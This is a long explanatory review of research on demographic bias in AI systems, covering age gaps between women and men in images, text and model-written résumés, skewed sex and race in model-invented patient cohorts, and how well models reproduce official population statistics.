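For a more direct test, the researchers matched 867 of their categories to official occupations. The available statistics gave men's and women's ages for only five broad industries, from 2019 to 2023. In sales, services and production, women were older than men every year, but Google's pictures showed men as older. In management, the age gap was larger in the pictures than in the official statistics every year.

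The three reversals are the study's best evidence of distortion, although the comparison is rough. The researchers gave every occupation in an industry equal weight, so a job with a few thousand workers counted as much as one with millions. Across industries, the ages in the pictures correlated at only 0.13 with the official ages. This could mean that the pictures have little to do with real ages, or that an industry's average age is a poor guide to the ages in its individual jobs. The reported confidence interval is narrow, at 0.11 to 0.15, but the official data cover only five industries over five years.

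The study describes the age gap as starkest in occupations with high status and pay. The relationship is statistically clear but very small. The gap has a correlation of 0.08 with perceived status and 0.11 with earnings, so earnings account for only about 1 percent of its variation. Some of the relationship may also reflect real age differences, if other well-paid professions resemble medicine.

### Word associations

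Delecourt told Dylan Walsh of UC Berkeley that the researchers studied text partly to rule out the effect of make-up and photo filters, which can make people look younger. Their main test used GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model trained mostly on web pages linked on Reddit.

Researchers wrote 50 sentences such as "he is a boy" and 50 counterparts such as "she is a girl". A language model represents each sentence or phrase as a long list of numbers, and the researchers calculated whether the numbers for each social category were closer to those for the male or the female sentences. They gave each category an age score in the same way, using paired sentences about young and old people. Across the 3,495 categories, those that scored as more male also tended to score as older, with a correlation of 0.87. "Intern" and "secretary" were near the young, female end, and "chairman of the board" and "director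 of research" near the old, male end. Eight other models, including GPT-4, had a similar pattern.

This correlation is far higher than any of those for images, but unlike them, it compares categories with one another. It shows that roles associated with men also tend to be associated with age. It doesn't show that a female director is younger in the text than a male one, and it can't be converted into years.

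The age score may also capture more than age. For the simpler models, the words that defined "old" were "adult", "senior" and "elder", and "senior" often refers to rank. The words for "young" were "child", "teenager" and "adolescent", so "nanny" could score as young because nannies look after children. The result still held with longer word lists, and GPT-2's scores helped predict real ages in official data, so those scores contain some information about age.

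### Résumés by GPT-4o mini

In 2024 the researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model then used in ChatGPT, to write résumés for 54 occupations. They used 16 female and 16 male names and made each request 20 times, which gave 34,560 résumés. Each résumé had to include a date of birth, a graduation date and the total years of relevant experience. Some names, such as Margaret, suggest an older person, so the researchers used names that earlier work had matched for perceived age, popularity and ethnicity.

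On average, the women were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 fewer years of experience. When the model chose the applicant's gender itself, the men were still 1.3 years older, so the result doesn't depend on the particular names.

The model's gap of 1.6 years was about 1.3 years wider than the national gap in 2023, which was 0.3 years. But the 54 occupations came from science and the arts and included astronauts, harpists, cardiologists and fashion models. Nobody knows the true gap for this mixture, and among cardiologists it could be larger than the model's.

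The model then scored each résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, with a correlation of 0.27 between age and score, and the advantage of age was greater for men. Older men scored highest, but among young applicants, women scored higher than men. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* reports that the model ranked female applicants as less qualified. This omits the result for young applicants, although the article mentions the young men further down.

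The differences in score were small. After adjustment for occupation and name, each year of age added 0.04 points, apparently on the 100-point scale. At that rate, ten years would add 0.4 points, and the average gap of 1.6 years would add less than 0.1. Most scores were above 90, so small differences could still affect a ranking. But the older applicants usually had more experience, which an employer might reasonably value. Because the résumés differed in content, their scores can't show how the model would treat a man and a woman with the same career.

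### From web text to résumés

Guilbeault and colleagues argue that ChatGPT learned the age gap from the internet and amplifies it. The first claim is plausible, since pictures, word associations and résumés all show a gap in the same direction. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), a review of research that uses AI to study culture, goes further by citing the study as an example of associations in text predicting how models write and judge résumés.

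The evidence linking the associations in text to the gaps in the résumés is indirect. The main text evidence comes from GPT-2, while the résumés come from GPT-4o mini, which has a different, unpublished training corpus. The article doesn't test whether the occupations with the strongest associations in text also have the largest gaps in the résumés. In Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* (2025), Guilbeault says the source of the bias is hard to pinpoint. Post-training could also have widened or narrowed the gap.

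To show that ChatGPT amplifies the age gap between women and men, the study would need a measurement of that gap, in years, in the training text, which it doesn't have. In celebrity photographs, the gap is three to six years. If the training text has a similar gap, ChatGPT has reduced it, since the ages in its résumés differ by 1.6 years. ChatGPT can still spread the distortion by repeating it to millions of users, even if it doesn't make the gap larger.

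*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) checks more directly whether the gender statistics of a model's fine-tuning data explain how the finished model behaves. To apply this approach to age, researchers would count the ages of women and men in each occupation in an open model's training text. Guilbeault and colleagues suggest that the male majority among Reddit users and Wikipedia editors may contribute to the gap, and that a corpus with more text by women might reduce it, but they did not test this.

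### How searching for pictures affects beliefs

Distorted pictures may also change what people believe about work. To test this, the researchers recruited a nationally representative sample of Americans, 459 of whom finished the task. Some searched Google Images for occupations, uploaded a picture of each, labelled the person's gender and estimated the average age of people in that job. A control group searched for things like apples and guitars, then estimated ages for the same occupations.

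For the same occupation, participants who had uploaded a picture of a woman gave an average age 5.46 years lower than those who had uploaded a picture of a man. The experiment randomly assigned participants to search for either occupations or apples, but they chose their own pictures. Someone who already thought of dancers as young women would be more likely to upload a picture of one. The difference therefore can't prove that image searches widen the perceived age gap by that amount, although one expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025) took it as causal proof.

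Comparing these two groups gives a much smaller effect. In the control group, people who thought women mostly did a job estimated its workers' average age as 2.15 years lower than people who thought men mostly did it, after adjusting for differences between occupations and between participants. Among those who searched for occupations, the gap between female and male pictures was 0.84 years wider, so the searches seem to have added less than a year to a gap that people already had in mind. Even this comparison is imperfect, because it sets one group's beliefs about a whole occupation against the gender of a single picture.

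The control group also recommended younger hires for occupations they associated with women. The correlation between how male a job seemed and its ideal hiring age was 0.58. The correlation is across different jobs, such as fashion model and chief executive, so it doesn't show that people would prefer a younger woman to an older one for the same job.

Guilbeault suggested to Walsh that such beliefs could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The experiment supports only the first step in that process, because participants gave their estimates right after uploading each picture and the researchers did not measure later beliefs or real hiring decisions.

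### Tests on other models

Unlike the résumé experiment, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared men and women with the same age, education and work history but different names. Each of 13 models decided whether to invite the applicants in 48,048 such pairs for a phone interview. Ten models favoured women, including GPT-4o mini, which invited them 1.85 percentage points more often than men. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, significantly favoured men, by 1.92 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini had no clear preference.

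This result is more consistent with the earlier one than it seems. All the jobs were entry-level, and GPT-4o mini had also scored young women above young men in the first experiment. The possible disadvantage for older women remains untested. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models whether organisations benefit more from hiring older or younger workers, and nine leaned towards older workers, but the questions did not distinguish between women and men.

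Newer models tend to make the people in their stories young, regardless of gender. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) collected 594 stories from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 on everyday subjects such as employment and online banking. When the request mentioned only "a person", the main character was usually a young adult and hardly ever middle-aged, although the median American worker is about 41.

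The clearest recent evidence of an age gap between women and men comes from image generators. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty et al., 2026) tested four of them with requests for photographs of men and women in 20 occupations. These programs start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. Each pair of requests used the same noise and differed only in the word for the person's gender, so that word must have caused any difference between the pictures. Age-estimation software rated the women as younger in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and generator, and the average gap ranged from 1.8 years in one generator to 9.1 in another.

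In three of the four generators, the age gap was wider for better-paid occupations, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.65. The correlation in Google's pictures was only 0.11, though the two studies used different occupations and methods. Women also looked younger in plain portraits with no occupation, so the true ages of women in particular professions cannot fully explain the gap.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tried a fix that needs no retraining. In the early steps, the program follows the average of its predictions for a man and a woman, then switches to the gender the user requested. This removed 79 to 97 percent of the difference in posture, activity and composition, which the early steps largely determine. The age gap shrank by only 29 to 40 percent, and the researchers conclude that correcting the rest would require changing the later steps.

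## Invented patients and real disease rates

For many diseases, registers and national surveys show what share of patients are women or belong to each ethnic group. Researchers can therefore ask a language model to invent a thousand patients with a disease and compare their sex and ethnicity with those of real patients.

There is good reason to expect a mismatch. Doctors write many of their descriptions of individual patients for teaching. Someone writing a teaching case wants students to recognise the disease, so they tend to choose a patient of the age, sex and race students associate with it. Someone writing a case report often chooses a patient because the illness was unusual in some way. Neither has any reason to choose patients in proportion to their numbers. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* (Seidel, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) notes that case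 collections written by experts cover a limited range of patients and don't record how many real people each case stands for. Research reviewed in *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts* (Veenhuizen and O'Malley, 2025) also found that anatomy books mostly picture men and that medical textbooks show too few people with dark skin.

### A thousand patients for each disease

In the first large test, *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (2024), Zack, Lehman and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe patients with each of 18 diseases. They ran ten versions of the request 100 times each per disease, then compared the patients' race and sex with published US figures.

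Results for sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, were among the most lopsided. Of 1,000 patients GPT-4 invented, 966 were Black and 810 were Black women. Black people and women do have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, but many patients belong to neither group. GPT-4 also exaggerated the share of women in other diseases that affect mostly women. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier medical studies for the real shares below.

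| Disease | Women among real patients | Women among GPT-4's patients |
|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 66% | 97% |
| Multiple sclerosis | 76% | 96% |
| Sarcoidosis | 64% | 84% |

For rheumatoid arthritis, the real odds are about 2 women to 1 man, but among the patients GPT-4 invented they were 38 to 1. If the model copied the odds in its corpus, women with the disease would need a selection weight about 20 times that of men. If it squared those odds, a weight about 3 times that of men would be enough. As with the Indian stories, we can't tell from the output alone which explanation is closer to the truth.

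For diseases that affect men and women about equally, such as COVID-19 and colon cancer, GPT-4 wrote about men more often. It generally wrote about Hispanic and Asian patients too rarely, except for tuberculosis and hepatitis B, where it included them too often.

In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models generated 36,000 cases of the same 18 diseases. The researchers define misrepresentation as a group's share of the generated patients minus its share of the real ones. If 60 percent of generated HIV patients are Black, compared with 40 percent of real ones, the misrepresentation is +20 percentage points. The table gives the median across the 18 diseases, with the range in brackets.

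| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
| White | −8.2 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +0.7) | −8.8 (−26 to +53) |
| Asian | −4.6 (−37 to 0) | −4.4 (−35 to +47) |
| Women | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |

Among o3-mini's invented patients, the share of at least one racial group was off by more than 20 percentage points for 14 of the 18 diseases. The count was 16 for DeepSeek-R1 and 12 for GPT-4. GPT-4 overrepresented Black patients by a median of 15 points. Docking and colleagues took the GPT-4 figures from the earlier article rather than rerunning the model, so the increase in large errors since GPT-4 is uncertain. But their prompts specified the United States, which should have made the newer models more accurate.

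They also read 20 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. The model often justified its choice of patient with phrases such as "more prevalent in", but never cited a figure. Such a phrase can be true and still give the wrong patients. If a group makes up 14 percent of a population and its members are three times as likely as other people to have a disease, the disease is more prevalent in that group. Yet the group accounts for only a third of the patients:

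0.14 × 3 / (0.14 × 3 + 0.86) = 0.33

A model that always chooses a member of the group will triple the group's share. Docking and colleagues suggest that reasoning may amplify stereotypes in this way, though 20 traces are weak evidence.

### Errors in different countries

Heart disease shows that exaggerating a real majority can't be the whole explanation. For *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* (2025), Krieger, Hameed and colleagues had GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o each write 15,000 cases covering 15 heart and circulatory conditions. Men made up 90 percent of GPT-4's heart-failure patients and 88 percent of its patients with high blood pressure. In the United States, men are about half of the patients with each condition, so there was no majority to exaggerate. The imbalance must have come from the training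 text or from post-training. Krieger and colleagues point out that cardiology has historically studied and written about women too little.

GPT-4 overrepresented men in 14 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. GPT-4o overrepresented men in 11 conditions, by an average of 19 points, and women in the other four, by an average of 17. GPT-4o still made 93 percent of heart-attack patients male, compared with 61 percent in reality.

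Models also invent too many men when the request names no disease. Veenhuizen and O'Malley asked two OpenAI models for 250 patients each from the United Kingdom. Men made up 65 percent of the patients from GPT-3.5 and 93 percent of those from a newer model, which the researchers call GPT-4-mini. Neither model produced anyone under 25 or over 56. In the 2021 census of England and Wales, 29 percent of people were under 25 and 24 percent were 60 or over. Older people see doctors more often, so the shortage of older patients is probably worse than this comparison with residents suggests.

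GPT-4-mini used nine combinations of first name and surname for its 250 patients. It called 186 of them John and gave 211 the surname Smith. GPT-3.5 used 104 combinations. A program that estimates ethnicity from names put the White British share of GPT-3.5's cohort at 74.4 percent, exactly the census figure, but found no Asian or Black patients. The program can miss such patients, since it would class a Black patient called John Smith as most likely White British.

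For China, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, tested three Chinese models on high blood pressure, diabetes and hepatitis B. Men again appeared too often, most of all in cases by Baidu's Ernie. They made up 79 percent of its patients with high blood pressure, although in the national survey they were a minority, at 42 percent. The models' other errors often went in opposite directions, as the figures for high blood pressure show:

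| Patients | National survey | Qwen | Ernie | Baichuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic minority | 10.3% | 20.2% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Low education | 79.5% | 17.8% | 90.9% | 33.3% |
| Low income | 78.5% | 43.9% | 94.8% | 73.6% |

The excess of men appears in American, British and Chinese patients. Errors in ethnicity depend partly on the country, because each has its own groups and stereotypes, but the Chinese results vary just as much from one model to another. Naming a country doesn't ensure that a model follows that country's statistics. When Zack and colleagues mentioned Canada, GPT-4 produced more White patients for most diseases, even though Canada is more racially diverse than the United States.

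Other details in a request can change the balance between men and women. *Assessing Large Language Model Performance Related to Aging in Genetic Conditions* reports that one model described 1.5 men for every woman when asked for adults with genetic conditions, but 1.8 women for every man when the request included added context.

### Tracing the gap through the corpus

To see how far such errors follow the training text, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, studied two families of base models, Pythia and Mamba, that learned only from the Pile, a public corpus. For each disease, they ranked racial groups, and separately men and women, in three ways:

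- **In the corpus:** how often words for the group appear within 250 tokens of the disease's name, for 89 diseases.
- **In the model:** how strongly the model favours sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", averaged over ten wordings.
- **In the world:** how common the disease is in each group according to US health surveys, which gave usable figures for only 15 of the diseases.

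They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of groups:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated ones. Five groups form ten pairs, so if two rankings agree on the order of seven pairs, τ is 0.4.

The models' rankings had almost no correlation with real disease rates at any model size. They usually agreed better with the corpus, particularly for gender, but still only loosely. In the Pile, White people were the racial group mentioned most often near 87 of the 89 diseases, while the models often ranked Black people first. Larger models generally followed the corpus less closely on gender but matched real disease rates no better.

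The comparison by race has two weaknesses. First, the survey figures are rates, while the corpus figures are raw counts. Indigenous Americans often have the highest rate of a disease, but White Americans can still be most of its patients because there are so many more of them. A model that completed "patients are usually" accurately would therefore rank the groups differently from the survey. Second, the researchers could not separate "white" as a race from "white" in phrases such as "white blood cells", which are common in medical text.

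Neither problem much affects the comparison of men and women, since there are about equal numbers of each. With only one pair to compare, τ is either 1 or −1 for each disease. An average near zero means the models put men and women in the right order for about half of the diseases, which is no better than chance.

These sentence scores are a poor guide to what a model knows about medicine, though. The study also tested Llama 2, whose training data is not public. Its largest version ranked White people first for all 89 diseases in Chinese and French, and Black people first for all 89 in Spanish. These answers depended on the language and never on the disease, so they can't reflect knowledge of diseases. The study also didn't ask the models to write about patients or state disease rates outright.

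Ahsan and colleagues looked inside a model that does write about patients. OLMo-7B-Instruct made 94 percent of its multiple sclerosis patients women, close to GPT-4's figure. They used a technique called activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal activity from one task to another:

1. They ran the model on the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved its activity at the word "Male" in one layer.
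2. They asked the model for a patient with multiple sclerosis.
3. As the model processed the end of the disease's name, they replaced its activity in the same layer with the saved activity.

When the researchers applied the saved activity at double strength or more, every patient became a man, and the quality of the text hardly changed. Activity saved from the word "prostate" also made patients male, and it changed "she" to "he" in sentences about nurses and secretaries. The model therefore seems to link a gender to the disease's name before it writes anything about the patient. Information about race was spread across more layers, and the researchers could only partly change it.

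This kind of editing can change an individual patient, but it doesn't produce the right mix of patients. Applying it to every multiple sclerosis case replaces an almost entirely female group with an entirely male one. To match the real proportion of men, a program would have to pick about a quarter of the cases at random and edit only those.

### Plausible patients in an impossible population

The clearest contrast between individuals and totals comes from a study of depression. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7 fill in questionnaires for invented Americans. The 120 profiles combined five racial groups, four gender identities, three income levels and two relationship statuses. Each model answered 60 times per profile, for 28,800 responses in total. Half of the requests presented the profile as a clinician's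 notes and half as a self-description.

The main questionnaire was the PHQ-8, which scores eight symptoms of depression from 0 to 3 each. Totals run from 0 to 24, and 10 is the usual threshold for moderate depression. The models gave only scores, without life stories for the patients. They were instructed to base the scores on the statistical likelihood of symptoms for that group in the US population. Keough used a national health survey from 2005 to 2018 as the ground truth.

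Most of the patients were plausible individually. Under a standard diagnostic rule, someone with a total score of 10 or more should also score at least 2 for either low mood or loss of interest. Of the responses with totals that high, 97.3 percent followed the rule, compared with about 89.6 percent expected if the eight answers were unrelated to one another. GLM-4.7 did no better than this chance rate, but the other three models did much better. Keough did not ask clinicians to review the cases, so "plausible" here means only that they pass this rule.

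As a group, the invented patients were far more depressed than the people surveyed. The survey data don't identify transgender people, so the comparison covers only cisgender profiles, those whose gender matches their sex at birth.

| PHQ-8 total | US adults | Generated patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 77.1% | 26.6% |
| 5–9 | 15.4% | 55.3% |
| 10–19 | 6.9% | 18.2% |
| 20–24 | 0.6% | 0% |

The generated patients had an average depression score of 7.0, compared with 3.0 for real adults. The models put too many people in the middle of the scale and produced no severe cases in 14,400 responses. A test of a screening programme on these patients would include more than twice the normal number of depressed people but none of the most seriously ill.

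The models also got differences between groups wrong. Real low-income adults score 2.0 points higher on average than high-income adults, but the models made the gap 4.8 points. Real Black adults score 0.33 points higher on average than White adults, but the invented Black patients scored 0.13 points lower than the White ones, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The small gap between Hispanic and White adults also disappeared. A researcher who used these patients to look for racial disparities could wrongly conclude that there were none.

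This finding and those of the studies in which models exaggerated racial differences can both be true, because the tasks were different. Zack and colleagues named a disease and asked a model for the patient's race, while Keough named the race and asked for how ill the patient was. A model can associate sarcoidosis with Black patients in the first task and still not associate Black patients with depression in the second.

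### How both can be true

Checking a single case can show whether such a patient could exist, but not how common such patients should be. A 60-year-old man with heart failure is realistic, and each of ten such cases would pass the check. If half of all patients are men, ten cases in a row about men would be suspicious, because that would happen by chance only about once in a thousand tries. If the model makes 90 percent of its patients men, a run like that will happen 35 percent of the time. The pattern appears only when someone reads the ten cases together and counts the men, which a doctor checking one case at a time has no reason to do.

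Keough relates this to precision and recall, two measures for programs that generate data. Precision is the share of generated examples that are realistic, and recall is the share of real variety that the examples cover. The invented depression patients have high precision on the one rule tested, but their recall is low because people with severe depression are missing and people with few symptoms are too rare.

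Some of the excess depression may come from the instructions, which suggested a clinical screening. People at a doctor's surgery are more depressed than the general public. Keough estimates that patients in ordinary primary care would average between 4.6 and 5.6, which leaves 1.4 to 2.4 points of the four-point excess unexplained. Depression has also become more common since the survey years. The average was about 4.0 in a 2021–2023 survey, though a switch from interviews to self-completed forms may explain part of the rise. The size of the excess is therefore uncertain. The absence of severe cases is harder to explain, because they would be more common in a clinic than in the general public.

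Keough also treats instability as a failure. When a model answered the same request twice, the severity category changed about a third of the time. That would be alarming if the model were assessing one person, but it is not clearly wrong if the model is simulating a population. The survey figures in the table imply that two American adults chosen at random would fall into different categories about 38 percent of the time.

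No simple correction would fix the totals. Subtracting four points from every score would bring the average close to reality, but nobody would then score above 15. Separate corrections for race, gender, income and relationship status would still miss some combinations by about 0.4 points, because the effects of these traits in the models aren't simply additive. The symptoms that tend to occur together also vary between groups, particularly between income levels and between transgender and cisgender profiles, and subtracting a constant from a group's scores can't change that.

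Keough thinks the models have learned a few standard pictures of a depressed person and adapt them to each profile. A general tendency to avoid the ends of a scale would also explain the missing severe cases, and it appears in the models' answers about anxiety and alcohol too. The study can't separate these explanations.

The size of the error for transgender people is unknown. The models gave transgender women an average of 10.1, compared with 7.4 for cisgender women, and all 16 severe cases in the full set were transgender patients. A US survey covered both depression and gender identity in 2022, but its public data omit the gender identity answers, and the survey dropped those questions in 2025.

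### The case for typical patients

A teaching case need not be a random patient. A lecturer introducing multiple sclerosis may do best to choose a female patient every time, and a request for one patient gives a model no indication that it should sample from a population. On this view, a thousand identical requests are a thousand separate requests for one good example. Docking and colleagues also suggest that models may default to prototypical cases, but they attribute this to patterns in the training data.

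The argument works for multiple sclerosis and rheumatoid arthritis, where most real patients are women. It works badly for heart failure and for high blood pressure in China, and it fails for depression. In these three cases the models produced a familiar patient who was not typical. Heart failure has no typical sex. Most patients with high blood pressure in China are women, but most of Ernie's were men. The most common depression score among American adults is 0, but among the generated patients it was 8, even though the instructions asked for likely answers.

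One typical patient is a sensible way to introduce a disease, but a course with twenty multiple sclerosis patients should include some men, who make up about a quarter of people with the disease. Proportions matter even more when developers use generated patients to train or test medical software.

The same associations may also affect diagnosis. Krieger and colleagues took 50 real hospital notes, changed only the patient's gender, and had GPT-4o list the ten most likely diagnoses. The rank of the correct diagnosis differed significantly in 11 cases. It ranked lower for women in eight of them and lower for men in three. Most of the differences were small, and the largest was for an aortic aneurysm, which had an average rank of 9.1 for a woman and 6.2 for a man.

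In Zack and colleagues' tests, changing the patient's race or gender affected where GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis in 7 of 19 teaching cases, but no group consistently got worse results. GPT-4 also didn't consistently rank a disease higher for the groups in which it is more common, so the differences probably didn't come from a sensible use of disease rates. Neither study tested whether the diseases whose invented patients were most distorted also had the largest differences in diagnosis.

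### Attempted repairs

The easiest fix to try is changing the prompt. Zack and colleagues asked GPT-4 to consider how common the disease is in each group, which made little difference. When they asked it to avoid bias, it overrepresented women and Black patients for every disease.

Xing and Gouliev (2025), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, gave five newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, more explicit instructions. They told the models to assign race according to epidemiological distributions and to avoid stereotypes. All five still deviated significantly from the real racial distribution for all ten diseases tested. To measure the deviation, the researchers used the chi-square statistic:

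χ² = sum over racial groups of (generated − expected)² / expected

With 100 patients per disease and five racial categories, chance alone would give a value of about 4. The averages ranged from 152 for GPT-4.1 to 211 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers didn't run the same models without the instructions, so the instructions may have helped somewhat. The result also weakens the defence that models are portraying typical cases, since these models were told to follow the real proportions.

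Xing and Gouliev then built an agent workflow, a system in which several model-driven programs share a task. One program searched the web, and another consulted a collection of patient cases with experts' diagnoses. They tested the workflow only on diagnosis, so the results provide no evidence about generated patients. Differences between racial groups shrank on some measures but not all. The collection contained the same kind of material as the test, so some of the improvement may have come from looking up similar answers.

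Docking and colleagues suggest showing the model its earlier cases to encourage variety, but they didn't test this. When Seth and colleagues did something similar with Indian stories, the proportions changed but did not reliably improve.

A more dependable approach is to choose the patient's characteristics outside the model and have the model write only the text. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example. GPT-4o gave almost every patient a penicillin allergy, so the developers had a program draw allergies at random according to national rates and put the result in the prompt.

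*Patient-Zero* (2025) extends this method to age, income, habits and other characteristics. The resulting patients matched the chosen statistics closely, but the researchers warn that this doesn't make them equivalent to a real clinical population. Even when each characteristic matches separately, the combinations can be wrong. A set of patients could have the right share of women and the right share of people with lupus, yet most of those with lupus could be men, when most real patients are women. *Patient-Zero* also tests some combinations, such as smoking and age, but no project can test all of them.

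Seidel and colleagues avoid much of this problem by starting from real patients. They took 50,000 assessments from 3.2 million contacts with Germany's out-of-hours medical service and sorted them into groups with similar complaints. For each of 514 groups, together covering 96.8 percent of the sample, a program constructed one representative case from real patients' answers, and a language model turned it into readable text. Each case is weighted by the size of its group, so researchers can estimate how many real patients a symptom checker's mistake would affect.

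Some distortion remains even with these weights. Women are over-represented by 13.5 percent, and 20 of the 121 recorded symptoms are missing, though each occurred in fewer than 0.5 percent of the sampled assessments. Using one case per group may explain part of the excess of women. If a group is 60 percent women and its representative case is a woman, she stands for the men as well. Using several cases per group would reduce this error but give doctors more cases to review. The method also needs millions of real records, and it covers only people who contacted the service.

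## Official statistics: what models state and what they generate

Keough's depression patients were too ill as a group, even though the models had instructions to follow the statistics. The models may never have learned those statistics, or may have learned them but failed to use them. To find out which, researchers have to ask the models for the figures directly. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test, built from ten large American datasets on work, income, education, health, drug use, household finances, politics and arrests.

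Researchers wanted to check a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that humanity has found a universal way to approximate distributions. Statistical theory gives a reason to doubt it, because each added trait multiplies the number of groups in a population. Five traits with four values each make 1,024 groups, and hardly anyone writes about most of them.

### Two ways of asking

The test has 169 tasks. In 75 of them, the model has to know how something varies with one trait, such as diabetes by state. The other 94 combine two to five traits, such as diabetes by age, education, sex, race and income. Plečko and colleagues gave open models the tasks in two forms.

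An example of a single-person question is "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?", with the answers A (yes) and B (no). The researchers look up the probability the model gives each letter. If A gets 0.01 and B gets 0.03, with the rest going to words that don't answer the question, the model's rate is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03), or 25 percent. They average the results over different orders of the answers, because models tend to prefer certain positions. The result is a generated distribution, since 25 percent is the share of yes answers one would expect after asking the model many times.

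In a probability question, researchers ask the model how likely it is that a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana. The model chooses between 0 percent, 100 percent and twenty bands of five percentage points, and the researchers use the midpoint of the band it favours to get its stated distribution.

To score a task, they add up the model's errors over all answers y and all groups g, and give larger groups more weight:

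D(model) = sum over g of share(g) × sum over y of |true rate of y in g − model's rate of y in g|

They then compare this distance with that of a naive baseline:

score = 100 × max(1 − D(model) / D(baseline), 0)

One baseline gives every answer the same probability. For yes-or-no outcomes in the tasks with several traits, another predicts 0 percent for everyone if the outcome applies to a minority and 100 percent if it applies to a majority. The formula uses whichever baseline is closer to the truth.

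Suppose the true rate is 20 percent and the model's rate is 30 percent. The model is 10 points too high for "yes" and 10 points too low for "no", so its distance is 0.2. A baseline of 0 percent has a distance of 0.4, and one of 50 percent has a distance of 0.6. Using the smaller baseline distance, the model's score is 100 × (1 − 0.2 / 0.4), or 50. Rates of 45 percent and 90 percent would both score 0. A model scores 100 if its answers are statistically indistinguishable from the survey's.

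### The scores

The open models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The table shows the best average score for each kind of task.

| Form of question | One trait | Two to five traits |
|---|---|---|
| Single-person | 22 | 17 |
| Probability | 41 | 33 |

The best models did about twice as well when stating a rate as when answering for one person, but neither result is good. They did best on arrests, degrees, occupations and the Census Bureau's figures on work and education. Agencies publish the tables for the first three on their websites, so the models may have learned the figures from their training text. Plečko and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation in two models and found no relationship between a model's certainty and its score. But their check was designed to detect memorised exam questions, and a model can learn from a published table without seeing the question.

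Plečko and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, on 63 of the tasks with several traits, using only probability questions. These models did better than the open models, but simply answering with the true overall average for every group would have scored 46 on these tasks. The researchers note that with this as the baseline, every model's score would have been close to zero.

### Is the baseline fair?

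The rule that scored 46 uses the true average from the survey, which the models had to supply from memory. If two groups of equal size have true rates of 10 and 30 percent, answering 20 percent for both scores 50 points. A model that answers 22 and 42 percent gets the gap between the groups exactly right but scores only 40, because both rates are 12 points too high.

The comparison is fair for a user who can look up the national average, because applying that average to everyone would usually be more accurate than asking the model about each group. But it is a poor test of whether models know how groups differ.

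A more serious problem is that low scores on the single-person questions don't show that a model lacks the figures. If 20 percent of a group have used a drug, the best guess about one unknown member is "no". A model that knows the rate exactly and always gives its best guess will therefore score 0, the same as a model that knows nothing. Low scores show only that the model's answers don't follow the population's proportions.

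The bands in the probability questions matter less. If the true rate is 20 percent, a model that picks a correct band has its answer recorded as 17.5 or 22.5 percent and scores 88, so rounding can't explain average scores of 41 and 33.

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) instead compared models' estimates with small samples of real data. It asked models for 178 averages from American health, salary and company data. Many were for groups defined by randomly chosen conditions, such as the average weight of adults with diabetes and a certain blood mercury level, so the answers were unlikely to be in the training text. Overall, a model's estimate was about as accurate as one based on five real observations.

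The result depended on the subject. For health, o4-mini came closer to the truth than a sample of 5 people in 74 percent of cases, a sample of 10 in 60 percent and a sample of 20 in 47 percent. For salaries, it came closer than a sample of 5 job advertisements in only 37 percent of cases. Even so, updating o4-mini's salary estimate with five advertisements gave a better answer than the advertisements alone in 71 percent of cases. The models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy.

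Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may well state more of the figures correctly. Research on newer models has focused on whether they can produce a distribution, which is a separate skill.

### Web access and further training

Plečko and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 on 11 tasks on which it had scored 0, this time with web access so that it could look up the statistics. It scored 0 on all 11 again. Eight of the tasks were about marijuana, two about health insurance and one about cigarettes.

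This is weak evidence against web search in general. The experiment included only tasks the model had failed completely, and because scores can't go below 0, an answer could improve a lot and still score 0. The baseline is also hard to beat when nearly everyone gives the same answer. If 92 percent of a group have health insurance, saying 100 percent is only 8 percentage points off. A search also may not find a page that gives marijuana use by age, sex and education together. The survey's individual records contain the answer, but the model would have to download and tabulate them. A system that can run code might do this, but the experiment didn't test one.

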